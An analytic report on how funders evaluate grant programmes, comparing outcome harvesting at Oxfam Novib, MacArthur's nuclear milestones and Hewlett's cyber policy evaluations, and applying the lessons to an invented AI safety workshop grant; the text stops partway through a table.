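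Step 6 usually stops short of recommendations because outside evaluators rarely know enough about an organisation's finances and politics to advise it. In one of Wilson-Grau and Britt's examples, managers had to make three years of funding decisions and wanted to know whether their past spending had been cost-effective. The evaluator noticed that the gender equity programme had few outcomes of its own. But the programme was partly meant to support the others, so he reasonably suggested that the staff discuss the question among themselves, though this left the managers without an answer.

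### What an outcome statement contains

An outcome statement sets out who changed what, when and where, and how the programme contributed. Evaluators often add a sentence on why the change matters. Wilson-Grau and Britt print an early draft about a women's fund and a finished statement about an employment fund, which differ as follows:

| Part of the statement | Vague draft | Well-formed statement |
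|---|---|---|
| Who | Not stated | The Palestinian Authority |
| What | A fund to support women's funds worldwide "is created" | Revitalised an employment fund for qualified people |
| When | Not stated | 2009 |
| Where | The United States | Palestine |
| Contribution | A 2008 report was a source of "information and inspiration" | A coalition followed up a 2007 research report with government talks and a campaign that mobilised 1.2 million people in 2008, then helped to secure international funding |

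In his comments on the draft, the evaluator asks who created the women's fund, when, and where exactly. He also asks whether the organisation did anything more active than publish a report. Without those details, an outsider would struggle to confirm or deny the claim.

The Palestinian statement is much easier to check, since a sceptic could look up the dates and ask the labour ministry what the coalition did. But it only lists activities that came before a change. A longer version adds that the ministry initially resisted the proposal, which makes the coalition's influence more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the ministry changed its mind. Rising unemployment or pressure from donors might have been the reason.

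Wilson-Grau and Britt are inconsistent about how strong the evidence must be. They write that evaluators establish contribution "beyond a reasonable doubt", but their criteria for a good statement require only a "plausible relationship" between the outcome and the organisation's actions. A busy evaluator will probably settle for the easier standard. None of the six steps in outcome harvesting requires her to rule out rival explanations, though a careful contribution analysis would.

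### The Oxfam Novib harvest

Oxfam Novib is the Dutch member of Oxfam, a confederation of organisations that fight poverty. Through its global programme, it spent €22 million on 38 partner organisations working on sustainable livelihoods and political participation. *Outcome "Harvesting"* (Majot, Richert and Wilson-Grau, 2011) evaluated the programme's results from 2005 to 2008. Wilson-Grau had developed the method, and he later used this harvest as an example in the Ford Foundation guide.

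Causal Map (2026), a software firm, revisited the evaluation in a draft paper on how far machines could help with such work. According to its account, Oxfam Novib wanted to know four things:

- To what extent had the partners achieved outcomes and contributed to changes in policy and practice?
- Had the programme responded effectively to a changing global context?
- Had the partners added value to Oxfam's campaigns?
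- How had the programme contributed to the partners' outcomes?

None of these addresses what would have happened without the programme, and the last one assumes that the programme contributed. The evaluators also rewrote part of their brief because they had agreed not to compare planned outcomes with actual ones. That is consistent with a method for unpredictable work, but it removed the most obvious way the programme could have failed the evaluation.

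The evaluators typically exchanged two or three rounds of drafts with each partner until they agreed on what had changed, when and where, why it mattered and what the partner had contributed. They budgeted an average of 11.5 hours per partner. Some partners spent two to four times as long as the evaluators did, so the organisations under evaluation did much of the work. Wilson-Grau and Britt report that the harvest produced nearly 200 outcomes from 30 partners and a 400-page document.

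The evaluators then tried to substantiate every second outcome, 112 in all. (This implies a total of about 224, so the two accounts may have counted differently.) Ninety-five independent people responded, and between them they covered 66 outcomes:

| Result of the check | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Fully substantiated | 30 |
| Partially substantiated | 21 |
| Mixed responses | 12 |
| Disagreement | 3 |
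| Nobody reached | 46 |

Taking every second outcome was a good choice because it kept anyone from picking the safest claims. The main problem is that the evaluators reached nobody for 46 of the outcomes. Outsiders disputed only 5% of the outcomes they reviewed, but the figure would be 44% if they had also disputed all 46 of the others. That is unlikely, but the missing answers make the low rate of disagreement less reassuring.

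The partners had also nominated the people who checked their claims. As Causal Map points out, the few disagreements could mean that the descriptions were accurate, or that this kind of checking rarely overturns anything. The evaluation has no figure for how often people nominated by somebody else disagree, which is needed to tell these explanations apart. A future harvest could produce this figure with little extra work by letting the organisation nominate half of the people and the evaluator choose the rest.

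The harvest supports the fairly modest conclusion that most of the partners could point to specific changes, and that outsiders who responded usually agreed with at least part of the description. Majot and colleagues warned against quantitative comparisons between outcomes. They described their collection as "not exhaustive" and as a sample of the outcomes that partners considered among their ten most significant.

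### Who may confirm an outcome

Substantiation means checking a claimed outcome with someone who knows about it and is independent of the organisation claiming it. Wilson-Grau and Britt call this person the substantiator. They suggest a short form on which she records whether she agrees with the description of the change and, separately, with the description of how the organisation influenced it.

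People who can answer one of the two questions may be unable to answer the other. In September 2011, Iran released a women's rights activist on bail after five months in prison. The Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID) had brought together groups working for her release, organised conference calls and arranged direct contact with UN agencies. Another member of the coalition could confirm that the calls took place. But only Iranian officials would know whether any of this affected their decision, and they would be unlikely to fill in an evaluator's form.

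The draft *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Carmen Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed advice. It treats consulting outsiders as essential to a rigorous harvest. Substantiators can include the project's intended beneficiaries, but evaluators should watch for power imbalances, since these people may depend on the project. Published documents can establish that a change happened, but they often contain too little about the organisation's contribution.

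An evaluator can check every outcome or select some for a stated reason. If a donor wants the evaluation for accountability, Wilson-Grau and colleagues recommend checking the outcomes that are in doubt or dispute. They advise contacting two or three people per outcome, because only one or two may reply. If the evaluator can't find anyone to ask, the outcome remains unsubstantiated, and she should list this among the study's limitations.

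They leave most of the rules on disagreement to the team but want it to discuss them before the interviews start. The team should decide what to do if an organisation stands by a statement that a substantiator rejects, or if two substantiators contradict each other. Wilson-Grau and Britt had earlier advised recording both views when the evaluator can't reconcile them. They also noted that some substantiators disagree only because a statement is incomplete, so a substantiator's comments matter more than the box they ticked.

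Under the one strict rule in the 2025 draft, an organisation may improve its statement after seeing the substantiator's response if the purpose is to learn, but not if it is to judge the programme. Without this rule, an organisation could soften a disputed claim until the substantiator accepted it, and readers would not know there had been a disagreement.

Wilson-Grau and colleagues describe three real harvests that differed in how much control the organisations had over the checking:

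- In Cambodia, partners nominated two or three people for each of 17 outcomes, and one of these, picked at random, reviewed the statement. All of the substantiators were beneficiaries of the programme.
- In Zambia, a project on HIV and social services harvested fewer than ten outcomes. It checked six of them with people whose contact details came from participants.
- In a five-year programme funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, staff had recorded 1,700 outcome statements. External evaluators sampled them, with special attention to those for which the programme claimed high significance and a large contribution, and chose the substantiators themselves.

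The Dutch evaluators also judged whether the programme's contribution was necessary for each outcome and whether it was sufficient. That comes much closer to the counterfactual than asking whether a description is accurate. The random draw in Cambodia was less of a safeguard because the partner supplied every name in it.

An outcome harvest of ActionAid Denmark's tax justice work shows how easily people in this position agree with staff. Staff rated their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage, and the evaluator lowered some ratings that had little documentation to support them. Outsiders then rated the contribution to 18 of the outcomes. Causal Map reports that they gave a lower rating than staff in only three cases, and that the largest gap was between a staff rating of 90% and an outsider's rating of 50%. Since staff had nominated these outsiders as well, the percentages suggest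 much more precision than the evidence supports.

### What a harvest leaves out

An evaluator who collects changes will not come across the meetings, reports and campaigns that changed nothing, so a harvest cannot show what share of efforts led to change. Eight of Oxfam Novib's 38 partners contributed no outcomes to the final collection. They may have been too busy to take part, or they may have had little to report, which would mean very different things for the programme. Asking for only ten significant outcomes also hides how many attempts each partner made.

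For the same reason, comparing harvests by size makes little sense. In 2011, three evaluators collected 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of a UN fund to end violence against women, which had spent $48 million. That comes to about $74,000 per outcome, against roughly €110,000 in the Oxfam Novib harvest. But the UN evaluators described each outcome in a sentence or two, while Oxfam Novib wanted several paragraphs, so the difference may have more to do with reporting requirements than with what the grantees achieved. The outcomes also vary in importance. BCcampus states in an open textbook that the method is not meant to identify impacts.

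One remedy is to harvest negative outcomes too. Wilson-Grau and Britt advise evaluators to ask for them directly, and to warn organisations that a purely positive list may suggest that their claims aren't credible or that they take too few risks. This could reveal some unwelcome effects, such as a harsher law that a government passed in reaction to a campaign. But it wouldn't help identify a programme that had no effect on anyone, because a negative outcome is still a change.

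Asking for bad news also conflicts with using the harvest to make funding decisions. Wilson-Grau and Britt consider a "non-punitive environment" fundamental to the method because organisations are less likely to remember and report their own failures. Organisations have a good reason to keep quiet about failures unless the funder promises that nobody will lose money over a bad report, but a funder that makes this promise can't use bad reports to cut funding. The evaluator can partly avoid this conflict by asking about failures among former staff and participants who don't depend on the next grant.

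Random sampling is more promising, but its usefulness depends on what the evaluator samples. Sampling outcomes from a finished harvest would show how accurate the list is, but not what is missing from it. To find what is missing, the evaluator needs to sample grants, events or participants before anyone knows which succeeded. Oxfam GB, the confederation's British member, did something similar with whole projects. According to Devex's *Impact evaluations everywhere*, it chose about 40 a year at random for evaluation so that it couldn't cherry-pick the most promising ones.

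Letting outsiders choose the substantiators, as in the Dutch example, makes the evidence for each outcome more independent but doesn't solve the denominator problem. Outsiders may also pass over the people who know most about an organisation's contribution, because those people have often worked closely with it.

Causal Map proposes another partial remedy, which it has not yet tried. The evaluator would sort the outcomes under objectives that the programme had written down in advance, then look for objectives with no outcomes. This can't show how many attempts failed, but it does allow a harvest to produce unfavourable findings. An organisation might still attach a minor outcome to every objective, so the evaluator should check how significant the outcomes are before treating an objective as met.

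### The five checks

The Oxfam Novib harvest does badly on most of the checks, but a funder could improve on it considerably without abandoning the method:

| Check | Oxfam Novib harvest | How to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | No, the evaluators agreed not to compare results with plans | Write down objectives and report which ones have no outcomes |
| Disinterested evidence | Partly: 95 outsiders responded, but the partners had nominated them | Let the evaluator choose the substantiators |
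| Denominator counted | No, the partners submitted their most significant outcomes | Add a random sample of grants or participants |
| Rival explanations tested | Weakly: substantiators could object, but the method doesn't require a search for other causes | Ask substantiators what else could explain the change |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Unclear | State in advance which findings would end or reduce a grant |

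Money was at stake when the evaluators finished. Oxfam Novib's *Monitoringsrapportage over 2010 en over 2007-2010*, a report to the Dutch foreign ministry, records that the government gave the organisation €58 million less in 2011 than in 2010, and that many partners had to stop work that Oxfam Novib had been funding. The government made this cut even though Oxfam Novib's application had scored 88 points out of 100, the highest of any large organisation. With less money, Oxfam Novib had to choose which partners to keep. The harvest would have been a poor guide, since each partner had described its own best results.

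### An outcome statement for the lab

In the invented example, the organiser might first write that the workshops "inspired leading academics and strengthened the AI safety field". Nobody could check that. A well-formed statement would read more like this:

> In September 2026, Eastmoor University opened an AI safety lab with a professor and five researchers. At a weekend workshop in September 2024, the organiser had introduced the professor to two of these researchers, whom she later hired.

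The foundation knows that all three attended a workshop, so it needs to substantiate only the organiser's claim about the introduction. The organiser would probably nominate the professor, who is well informed and doesn't work for the organiser but may hope for money from the same foundation. The foundation should also choose people itself, such as the two researchers and a colleague who worked with the professor before the workshop. It would learn more by asking the researchers how they met her than by showing them the statement and asking if they agree.

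Suppose one researcher replies that he had already written two papers with the professor by 2024. The lab is still a real outcome, but this part of the contribution claim is wrong. The organiser might then say that the workshop "deepened an existing collaboration". Since the foundation is deciding on a second grant, it should record the original claim as disputed and treat the new wording as a separate claim needing its own evidence.

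Even a fully substantiated statement would cover only three of the 180 participants. The foundation could therefore draw 30 names at random and ask each person what they have done differently in their work since the workshop, without suggesting that the workshop was the reason. This sample would have a 58% chance of including nobody from the lab, which is fine because the foundation already knows about them. One person may have started a reading group, another may have dropped plans for a PhD in AI safety after a discouraging weekend, and many will probably report no change. The foundation could make 30 phone calls well within its three months. It should report separately how many people it failed to reach, since unreached people were the largest group in Oxfam Novib's check.

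## Theory-of-change milestones in MacArthur's nuclear programme

A funder that uses theory-of-change milestones evaluates its work mainly by comparing results with plans, which Oxfam Novib's evaluators agreed not to do. A milestone is an intermediate result, named in advance, that should appear by a given date if the theory of change is right. If it doesn't appear, the funder has a reason to doubt the theory or the work before spending the rest of the money.

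The MacArthur Foundation set milestones for Nuclear Challenges, its programme on nuclear weapons. In September 2020, its evaluators reported that the programme was not on course to reach them. Within months, the foundation decided to leave the nuclear field.

### A stable regime by 2025, an agreement by 2030

MacArthur started Nuclear Challenges in 2015 as one of its "big bets", which are time-limited programmes that aim for transformative change. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. The foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020 (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020, *Nuclear Challenges*). The grants paid for policy research, fellowships in Congress, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival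 countries.

The theory of change ran as follows:

1. In the short term, grantees produce credible policy proposals, officials learn more about nuclear issues, countries keep talking to each other, and the field gains capacity.
2. By 2025, the nuclear regime is stable. The regime is the set of treaties, national policies, principles and habits through which countries manage nuclear risk.
3. By 2030, countries negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material.
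4. They then stop producing the material and eliminate their stocks.

Gienapp and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 2025 date assumed a president who supported the regime might win the 2020 US election and would then need the whole term to stabilise it.

In 2019, more than four years after the first grants, MacArthur's board approved the version of the theory of change that the evaluators tested. Several grantees said they had known little about the strategy when they received their money. The milestones therefore can't have guided the early grants very closely, but they were set before the evaluation and well before their deadlines.

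### Looking for a line of sight

Gienapp and colleagues work for ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur hired in November 2017. In 2020 they could not yet observe outcomes for 2025, so they asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the milestones, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching them. To answer this, the evaluators first check whether the early outcomes have appeared, then judge whether those outcomes are strong enough to bring about the next ones. According to the MacArthur Foundation, ORS also had to assess whether the theory of change was valid and whether world politics still offered openings for progress.

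ORS conducted 146 interviews between May 2019 and May 2020. Its methods annex, the MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches*, gives the response in each group and is frank about the likely biases:

| Group | People interviewed | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 77 of 85 (some twice) | Hoped for further funding |
| Fellows in Congress | 14 of 16 | Wanted the fellowship to continue |
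| US and European officials | 21 of 40 | Grantees suggested most of them |
| Other experts | 24 of 41 | MacArthur's nuclear team helped to select them |

A survey of grantees did worse, with only 53 of 118 (45%) answering the questions on long-term outcomes and 12 of 35 (34%) answering those on US weapons policy. ORS admitted that the low response limited the survey's usefulness. Two other sources did not depend on what grantees chose to report. One subcontractor analysed posts from more than 700 Twitter accounts belonging to members and committees of Congress, and another scored members' votes and co-sponsorships on nuclear bills over six Congresses.

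Most of the biases in the interviews would have made the programme look better than it was, which makes ORS's finding of a lack of progress towards the main goals more believable.

### Early gains and weak links

Grantees achieved some of the short-term outcomes, probably most clearly on submarine fuel. American naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and grantees urged Congress to fund research into a less dangerous fuel. Congress began to do so in 2016 with $5 million a year and doubled the amount in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had influenced the decision.

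Other gains are harder to credit to the grants. Grantees had long argued against a plant in South Carolina that was to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, and the government closed the project in 2018. But its projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which might have ended it without their help. In the most recent Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. Gienapp and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much fellows influenced their hosts' legislation. Senators who already care about nuclear weapons are presumably more likely to want a fellow.

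The link from these gains to the 2025 milestone was weak. MacArthur had chosen four measures of a stable regime, and ORS found two of them intact:

| Measure | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| No new countries with nuclear weapons | Held |
| No significant increase in the number of weapons | Held, but the US and Russia were upgrading theirs |
| Little or no erosion of treaties and norms | Failed: the US had pulled out of three agreements |
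| Policymakers regard the regime as stable | Failed |

ORS looked for a connection between the grants and the two good results and found none. Both results would probably have occurred without the programme, so the measures were poor tests of it. A funder that only counted measures could have reported that it was halfway to its goal.

There was also no clear path to the 2030 agreement. Grantees had helped to draft and promote a treaty to ban further production of weapons material, but talks at the United Nations had stalled. Global stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from an estimated 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 tonnes in 2019, which was well within the margin of error, and plutonium stocks rose slightly. ORS found no sign that the grants had affected either stockpile.

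Gienapp and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the lack of progress, including hostile politics, insufficient data and gaps in the theory itself. They identified some of these gaps. Grantees could reach senior officials but seldom the political leaders who take the major decisions. The programme paid for almost no work to build public pressure. Nobody had defined how stable the regime had to be before an agreement became possible.

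### Palliative, stabilising and transformative gains

The evaluators also sorted gains by their effect on the overall trend, using a distinction from Liz Ruedy of the Democracy Fund, another American foundation. Palliative gains soften a decline, for example by keeping unofficial talks going while treaties collapse. Stabilising gains prevent further decline, for example by blocking a harmful bill. Transformative gains turn the trend in a better direction, as an agreement to end production of weapons material would.

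Distinguishing between palliative, stabilising and transformative results prevents a funder from treating all progress as progress towards its goal. MacArthur had classed its work in Congress as transformative, but ORS found that the resulting legislation was mostly palliative or stabilising. This fell short of what the theory of change required, because slowing the regime's decline would not by itself produce a stable regime by 2025.

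Palliative gains are also the hardest to test. After the US turned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA), MacArthur paid for work to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee recalled the reasoning that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death". That may well be right, but MacArthur could credit the grants with saving the deal if it survived and with delaying its collapse if it didn't. A funder can test such a claim only if it has written down how fast it expects things to get worse without the grants. ORS credited the programme with palliative gains but does not seem to have had such a forecast to compare them with.

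### The exit from the nuclear field

Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* quotes Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team at the time, as saying that MacArthur decided to wind down the programme because the investments and the political situation "did not offer a line of sight to our ultimate Big Bet goal". The foundation then spent roughly $30 million on a final round of 52 grants, which it called the capstone.

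ORS evaluated the capstone too. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews, about half of them with people outside the grantee organisations. It rates four areas of work on a scale of no, some, mixed and good progress:

| Area of work | Grants | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5M | Mixed |
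| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3M | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | Some |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8M | Good |

The scale has no rating for decline, which was a real possibility for a field about to lose its largest funder. All the main organisations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding, but most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. One of the projected outcomes in this area was "positive relationships" with the grantees, who had just received flexible funding and said they were grateful for it. The result in the first area, the closest to field-building, was discouraging. Programmes had brought in more women and people of colour, but a few grantees observed that these newcomers were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

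Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the roughly $47 million a year that private donors gave for nuclear issues. She expected another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, to fill much of the gap with about $10 million a year. But Longview had been counting on money from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and afterwards it had far less to give. Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, also predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She was close to the affected organisations when she made this forecast, and nobody seems to have counted how many experts left.

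Acting on a bad verdict is more dangerous when funding is concentrated. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of AI safety funding in 2025, so its sudden departure would probably do even more damage. A dominant funder can limit this risk by attaching smaller consequences to each milestone, such as closing one line of grants while keeping the others.

### Did the milestones work?

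The case for the method is that MacArthur wrote down what it expected, paid outsiders to check whether it happened, published their unwelcome findings and stopped funding the programme. According to the capstone evaluation, Nuclear Challenges ended earlier than planned, after a review in late 2020. The programme always had a time limit, but the review seems to have changed the foundation's plans.

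But the evaluation may not have been the main reason. MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing its priorities, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation by mid-2020. People in the field have suggested that the programme had no champion left. Chang's explanation is compatible with this, since an unfavourable report does more harm to a programme that nobody senior wants to defend. There is no way to know whether MacArthur would have continued after a favourable report.

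The decision also went further than the evidence supported. ORS had judged one strategy and its deadlines, and it recommended changes to the theory and new openings for grants. The MacArthur Foundation warned readers that ORS had not assessed the wider nuclear field or grantees' efforts in general, and called any broader use of the findings "a misuse of this report". Yet the foundation withdrew from the whole field, including work that had little to do with the 2025 and 2030 goals. In *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's retrospective page on the programme, staff write that ORS found grantees had "a significant impact" on reducing nuclear risk. This is much more positive than ORS's evaluation, which described the effect on the regime as palliative.

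The most serious objection is that the work may have been sound and failed because of politics. The Trump administration withdrew from treaties that grantees were trying to protect, and no research institute could have stopped it. Teles and Schmitt, who distrusted interim goals because political progress is uneven, would add that a poor position in 2020 is weak evidence about 2025. The condition behind the 2025 date was met soon after ORS reported, when Joe Biden won the election, so MacArthur gave up on the milestone just as its theory was about to get a fairer test.

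Still, later events mostly support ORS's forecast. It had warned that a Biden victory would not undo the damage to relations with Russia. By 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Toma saw no prospect of a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The hostile politics was partly bad luck, but MacArthur was responsible for keeping an unrealistic target after the conditions for it had disappeared. It recognised the danger in 2017 and put more money into protecting the regime, but left its methods and expected outcomes largely unchanged.

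An earlier evaluation by the same consultancy shows how much findings depend on the question an evaluation asks. The Hewlett Foundation made 128 nuclear grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014. In *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), ORS Impact declined to judge the initiative within a "success/failure" framework because policy change is so unpredictable. It asked instead where the grants had made a difference and where meaningful progress had occurred. Both questions allow the answer "nowhere", but that answer was unlikely after 35 interviews, mostly with people connected to the initiative or its field.

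Hewlett's evaluation found three notable impacts. One was a campaigning network that helped win approval of New START in 2010. Hewlett had not listed such a network among its targets, so an evaluator who only checked milestones might have missed its best result. Hewlett's gentler verdict may also reflect the friendlier politics of the Obama years, so the comparison with MacArthur doesn't prove that dated milestones produce harsher judgments. Hewlett's evaluation could hardly have ended the programme, because the foundation had already made its last grants.

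On the five checks, MacArthur's 2020 evaluation does better than the other two:

| Check | MacArthur, 2020 | MacArthur capstone | Hewlett, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Mostly: dated milestones, but approved after years of grants | Partly: projected outcomes without thresholds | No, the evaluators looked for progress in retrospect |
| Disinterested evidence | Partly: most interviews were with grantees, but voting records were independent | Partly: about half the interviews were with outsiders | Partly: grantees, staff and advisors gave most of the interviews |
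| Denominator counted | Mostly: it covered the whole strategy, including stalled work | Mostly: it covered nearly all the grants | Partly: the evaluators read reports on all the work but focused on notable impacts |
| Rival explanations tested | Weakly: ORS could not separate politics from flaws in the theory | Weakly | Weakly: ORS said Hewlett was not the sole cause |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Yes, though new leadership may have mattered more | No, the programme was ending | No, the grants were over |

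### Telling bad work from bad luck

The fourth check is the weak point. MacArthur's milestones could reveal that the programme was failing, but they could not reveal why. A milestone can do more if the funder specifies the following when it makes the grant:

- a result close enough to the grant that good work would clearly raise the odds of it
- a threshold, and a person outside the programme who will judge whether the grantee has reached it
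- the outside conditions that the result depends on, and how anyone will know if they have failed
- a forecast of what would happen without the grant
- the decision that will follow if the grantee misses the milestone, with a separate decision for a miss after the conditions have failed

The first item greatly affects how much a funder can learn from a missed milestone. Suppose a funder is 50% confident that a programme's work is sound. When the politics are hostile, sound work might miss a distant goal such as a global treaty 97% of the time, and poor work 99% of the time. A miss should lower the funder's confidence only to about 49%. Now suppose the milestone is that officials use a grantee's proposal when they are already making a decision on that subject. If sound work would miss this 30% of the time and poor work 80% of the time, a miss should lower the funder's confidence to about 27%.

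ORS came close to applying a test like the second one. It found that grantees had contributed to policy when governments were actively considering a decision, and described four examples from the United States, Japan and Finland. This suggests that at least some of the work was good and that there were too few openings. But ORS picked the clearest examples and did not list the decisions on which grantees had tried and failed. Without that list, we can't tell whether grantees succeeded on four decisions out of six, which would be excellent, or four out of 60, which would suggest that they were also part of the problem.

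A funder doesn't always need to settle this question. If politics is likely to stay hostile, the money may do more good elsewhere, even if the grantees were excellent. In that case the funder should say that it is leaving because the bet no longer looks promising, so that other donors don't mistake its exit for a judgment on the grantees.

### Two milestones for the next workshops

In the invented example, the foundation named no milestones before the first six workshops. It can't do so fairly now, because it already knows about the lab. But it can set them for the second grant, which would pay for six more workshops in 2027 with another 180 participants:

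| | First milestone | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 June 2028 | 31 December 2029 |
| Result | At least 27 participants have started AI safety work | A university has opened an AI safety group with at least two members who met at these workshops |
| What doesn't count | Work that they had already planned when they applied | A group that its leader had proposed before attending |
| Expected without the workshops | About 9 people | None |
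| Outside condition | None, since jobs, courses and volunteer projects all count | Another funder is paying for academic AI safety posts in 2028 |
| Who judges | A researcher chosen by the foundation | The same researcher |
| If missed | No third grant | If the condition held, the foundation stops treating new labs as a reason to fund workshops |

The first milestone is the better test because it depends on many people. The organiser would fall short of 27 less than 5% of the time if each participant had a 20% chance of starting such work, and would reach 27 less than 5% of the time if that chance were only 10%. These figures assume that participants decide independently, which is not quite true of people who met at the same weekend. The weakest entry is the guess that 9 people would have started anyway. A major AI incident in 2027 could push that number much higher, so the foundation should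 also ask applicants who didn't get a place what they went on to do.

The second milestone depends far more on luck. Even if a series of six workshops leads to one new lab on average, about 37% of such series would lead to none. Missing the milestone would therefore be weak grounds for ending the organiser's funding, and a single new lab would be only slightly better grounds for continuing it.

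## Grantee interviews in Hewlett's cyber policy programme

Foundations often evaluate field-building by interviewing the people they funded. The Hewlett Foundation did this for its Cyber Initiative, a programme to build a field of experts on cyber policy, which covers computer security and related subjects such as encryption, surveillance and privacy. Hewlett's evaluators found a much stronger field after a decade of rising interest in cybersecurity, whereas MacArthur's saw little progress during a period when nuclear politics worsened. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in cyber policy came from Hewlett's grants.

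The programme ran from 2014 to 2023 and spent $163.6 million, nearly all of it on 344 grants, according to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), its final evaluation, by the outside consultancy Informing Change.

### How close a precedent it is

In 2014 cyber policy resembled AI safety in several ways. It was a young field, and few people understood both the technology and how governments make decisions. Hewlett was nearly the only foundation in the field when it entered, and Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* described it much the same way in 2018. Hewlett spent much of the money on universities that would train new experts, and it didn't campaign for any particular law.

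The main difference is that Hewlett had no view on which policies the new experts should support. AI safety funders want to prevent a particular kind of harm, so a larger field is of little use to them if its members work on the wrong problems. Hewlett also had time to wait for students to graduate and rise through government, while Coefficient Giving believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Hewlett's ten-year programme also cost less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone.

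### What Hewlett promised

Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014), in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, asked Hewlett's board for $4 million a year for five years. Their theory of change was that independent research and meetings between government, companies and outside experts would increase trust and improve debate. A field would then develop that could tackle problems no single group was addressing. They set four goals for the first five years, all of which would have been easy to meet:

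| Five-year goal | A weak result that would arguably meet it |
|---|---|
| Beginnings of a network exist | Experts from a few sectors meet regularly |
| Early signs of a framework to address cybersecurity | One think tank publishes a promising proposal |
| More funders and more funds | One other foundation makes a small grant |
| Critical information gaps filled | Grantees publish research that some officials use |

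The memo therefore named no result that would clearly count as failure. It allowed that the programme might have no impact and proposed outside evaluations after two and five years. But Garcia and colleagues left the decision about when to stop to future discussions with the board.

By 2016 Hewlett regarded network-building as its most important outcome. Its strategy rested on four hypotheses about what would help: mapping the field, bringing together people from different sectors, letting experts work outside their own sector, and creating shared resources such as a library of policy documents. These hypotheses are testable, but the version evaluators sent to interviewees included no threshold for trust or influence below which Hewlett would abandon one.

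In November 2017, a year earlier than planned and before the five-year evaluation was due, the Hewlett Foundation's board renewed the programme until 2023 at $10 million a year. It acted early because high-profile breaches and threats to Western democracies had made cybersecurity more prominent. In its announcement, the foundation said it expected strong institutions, more sophisticated policy debate, new degree programmes, rising enrolment and, "most of all, good jobs" for people entering the field. It said it would measure success by "progress" in these areas, but again did not say how much progress would be enough.

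### The critical evaluation of 2016

Hewlett's first outside evaluation was much harsher than these soft goals suggest. Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), which Hewlett published in 2018, drew on grant documents, related research and more than 40 hours of interviews with over 30 people. About half were grantees, and the rest were experts who could comment on grantees or the field. Half of the network-building grants had not yet produced a written report, so the consultants had to rely more on opinion.

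The three largest grants received the strongest criticism. In 2014 Hewlett gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, a total of $45 million, which was more than twice the five-year budget in the original memo. These grants made up about 70% of the programme's approved grantmaking. Over half of the interviewees doubted that universities did enough policy-relevant research, engaged with policymakers or worked fast enough to influence policy. Every former policymaker interviewed seriously doubted that most academic work on cyber policy was useful. One respected expert at a university with a $15 million grant said he would never advise a student to follow his career path, because no department had a place for his kind of work and he couldn't get tenure.

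Interviewees were more positive about fellowships that placed technical experts in government, and about small groups that met repeatedly to write practical proposals. A Harvard centre convened one such group and produced an influential report, *Don't Panic*, for about $380,000 to $500,000. Camber Collective rightly cautioned that comparing these projects with the universities' work was unfair to the universities, since short grants tend to produce visible results sooner.

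The consultants also found that Hewlett had probably spread its remaining money too thinly and that other funders were slow to appear. One grantee was taking money from its other programmes to keep its cyber work going and expected to cut back soon.

The consultants probably encouraged criticism by promising confidentiality, interviewing many outsiders, and asking directly what had "missed the mark" and whether Hewlett was doing inadvertent harm. But some of the criticism may have been biased, since grantees with small grants had a reason to disparage the large ones, and the consultants attributed some complaints to jealousy. Hewlett's programme officer had also helped to develop the list of interviewees, several of whom praised his talent for introducing people to each other.

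The evaluation influenced later grants. The Hewlett Foundation said the evaluation had helped show that the programme was trying to do too much, and switched to larger, longer grants for fewer organisations. It was less receptive to the doubts about universities. When it announced the renewal, it said that the three large grants "have already borne fruit", although Camber Collective had found it too early to judge them clearly. It went on funding universities, and by the time it published *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, it had made nearly 60 grants to more than 20 of them. The harshest findings concerned grants that Hewlett had already committed to, so they could do little to change those grants.

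### The favourable evaluation of 2023

Starting in summer 2022, Informing Change reviewed internal documents and earlier studies, used survey data that Camber Collective had collected, and interviewed Hewlett's staff and "a sampling" of grantees, supporting consultants and other funders. The executive summary doesn't give the number of interviews or explain how the evaluators chose grantees, leaving both to the full report. It also quotes field experts, but its list of interviewees doesn't include graduates, their employers or organisations that Hewlett turned down.

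Its findings were largely positive, with some important doubts:

| Area | Favourable findings | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and talent | Enrolment rose at the funded universities, and others started programmes | Demand for graduates with cyber policy expertise was still low |
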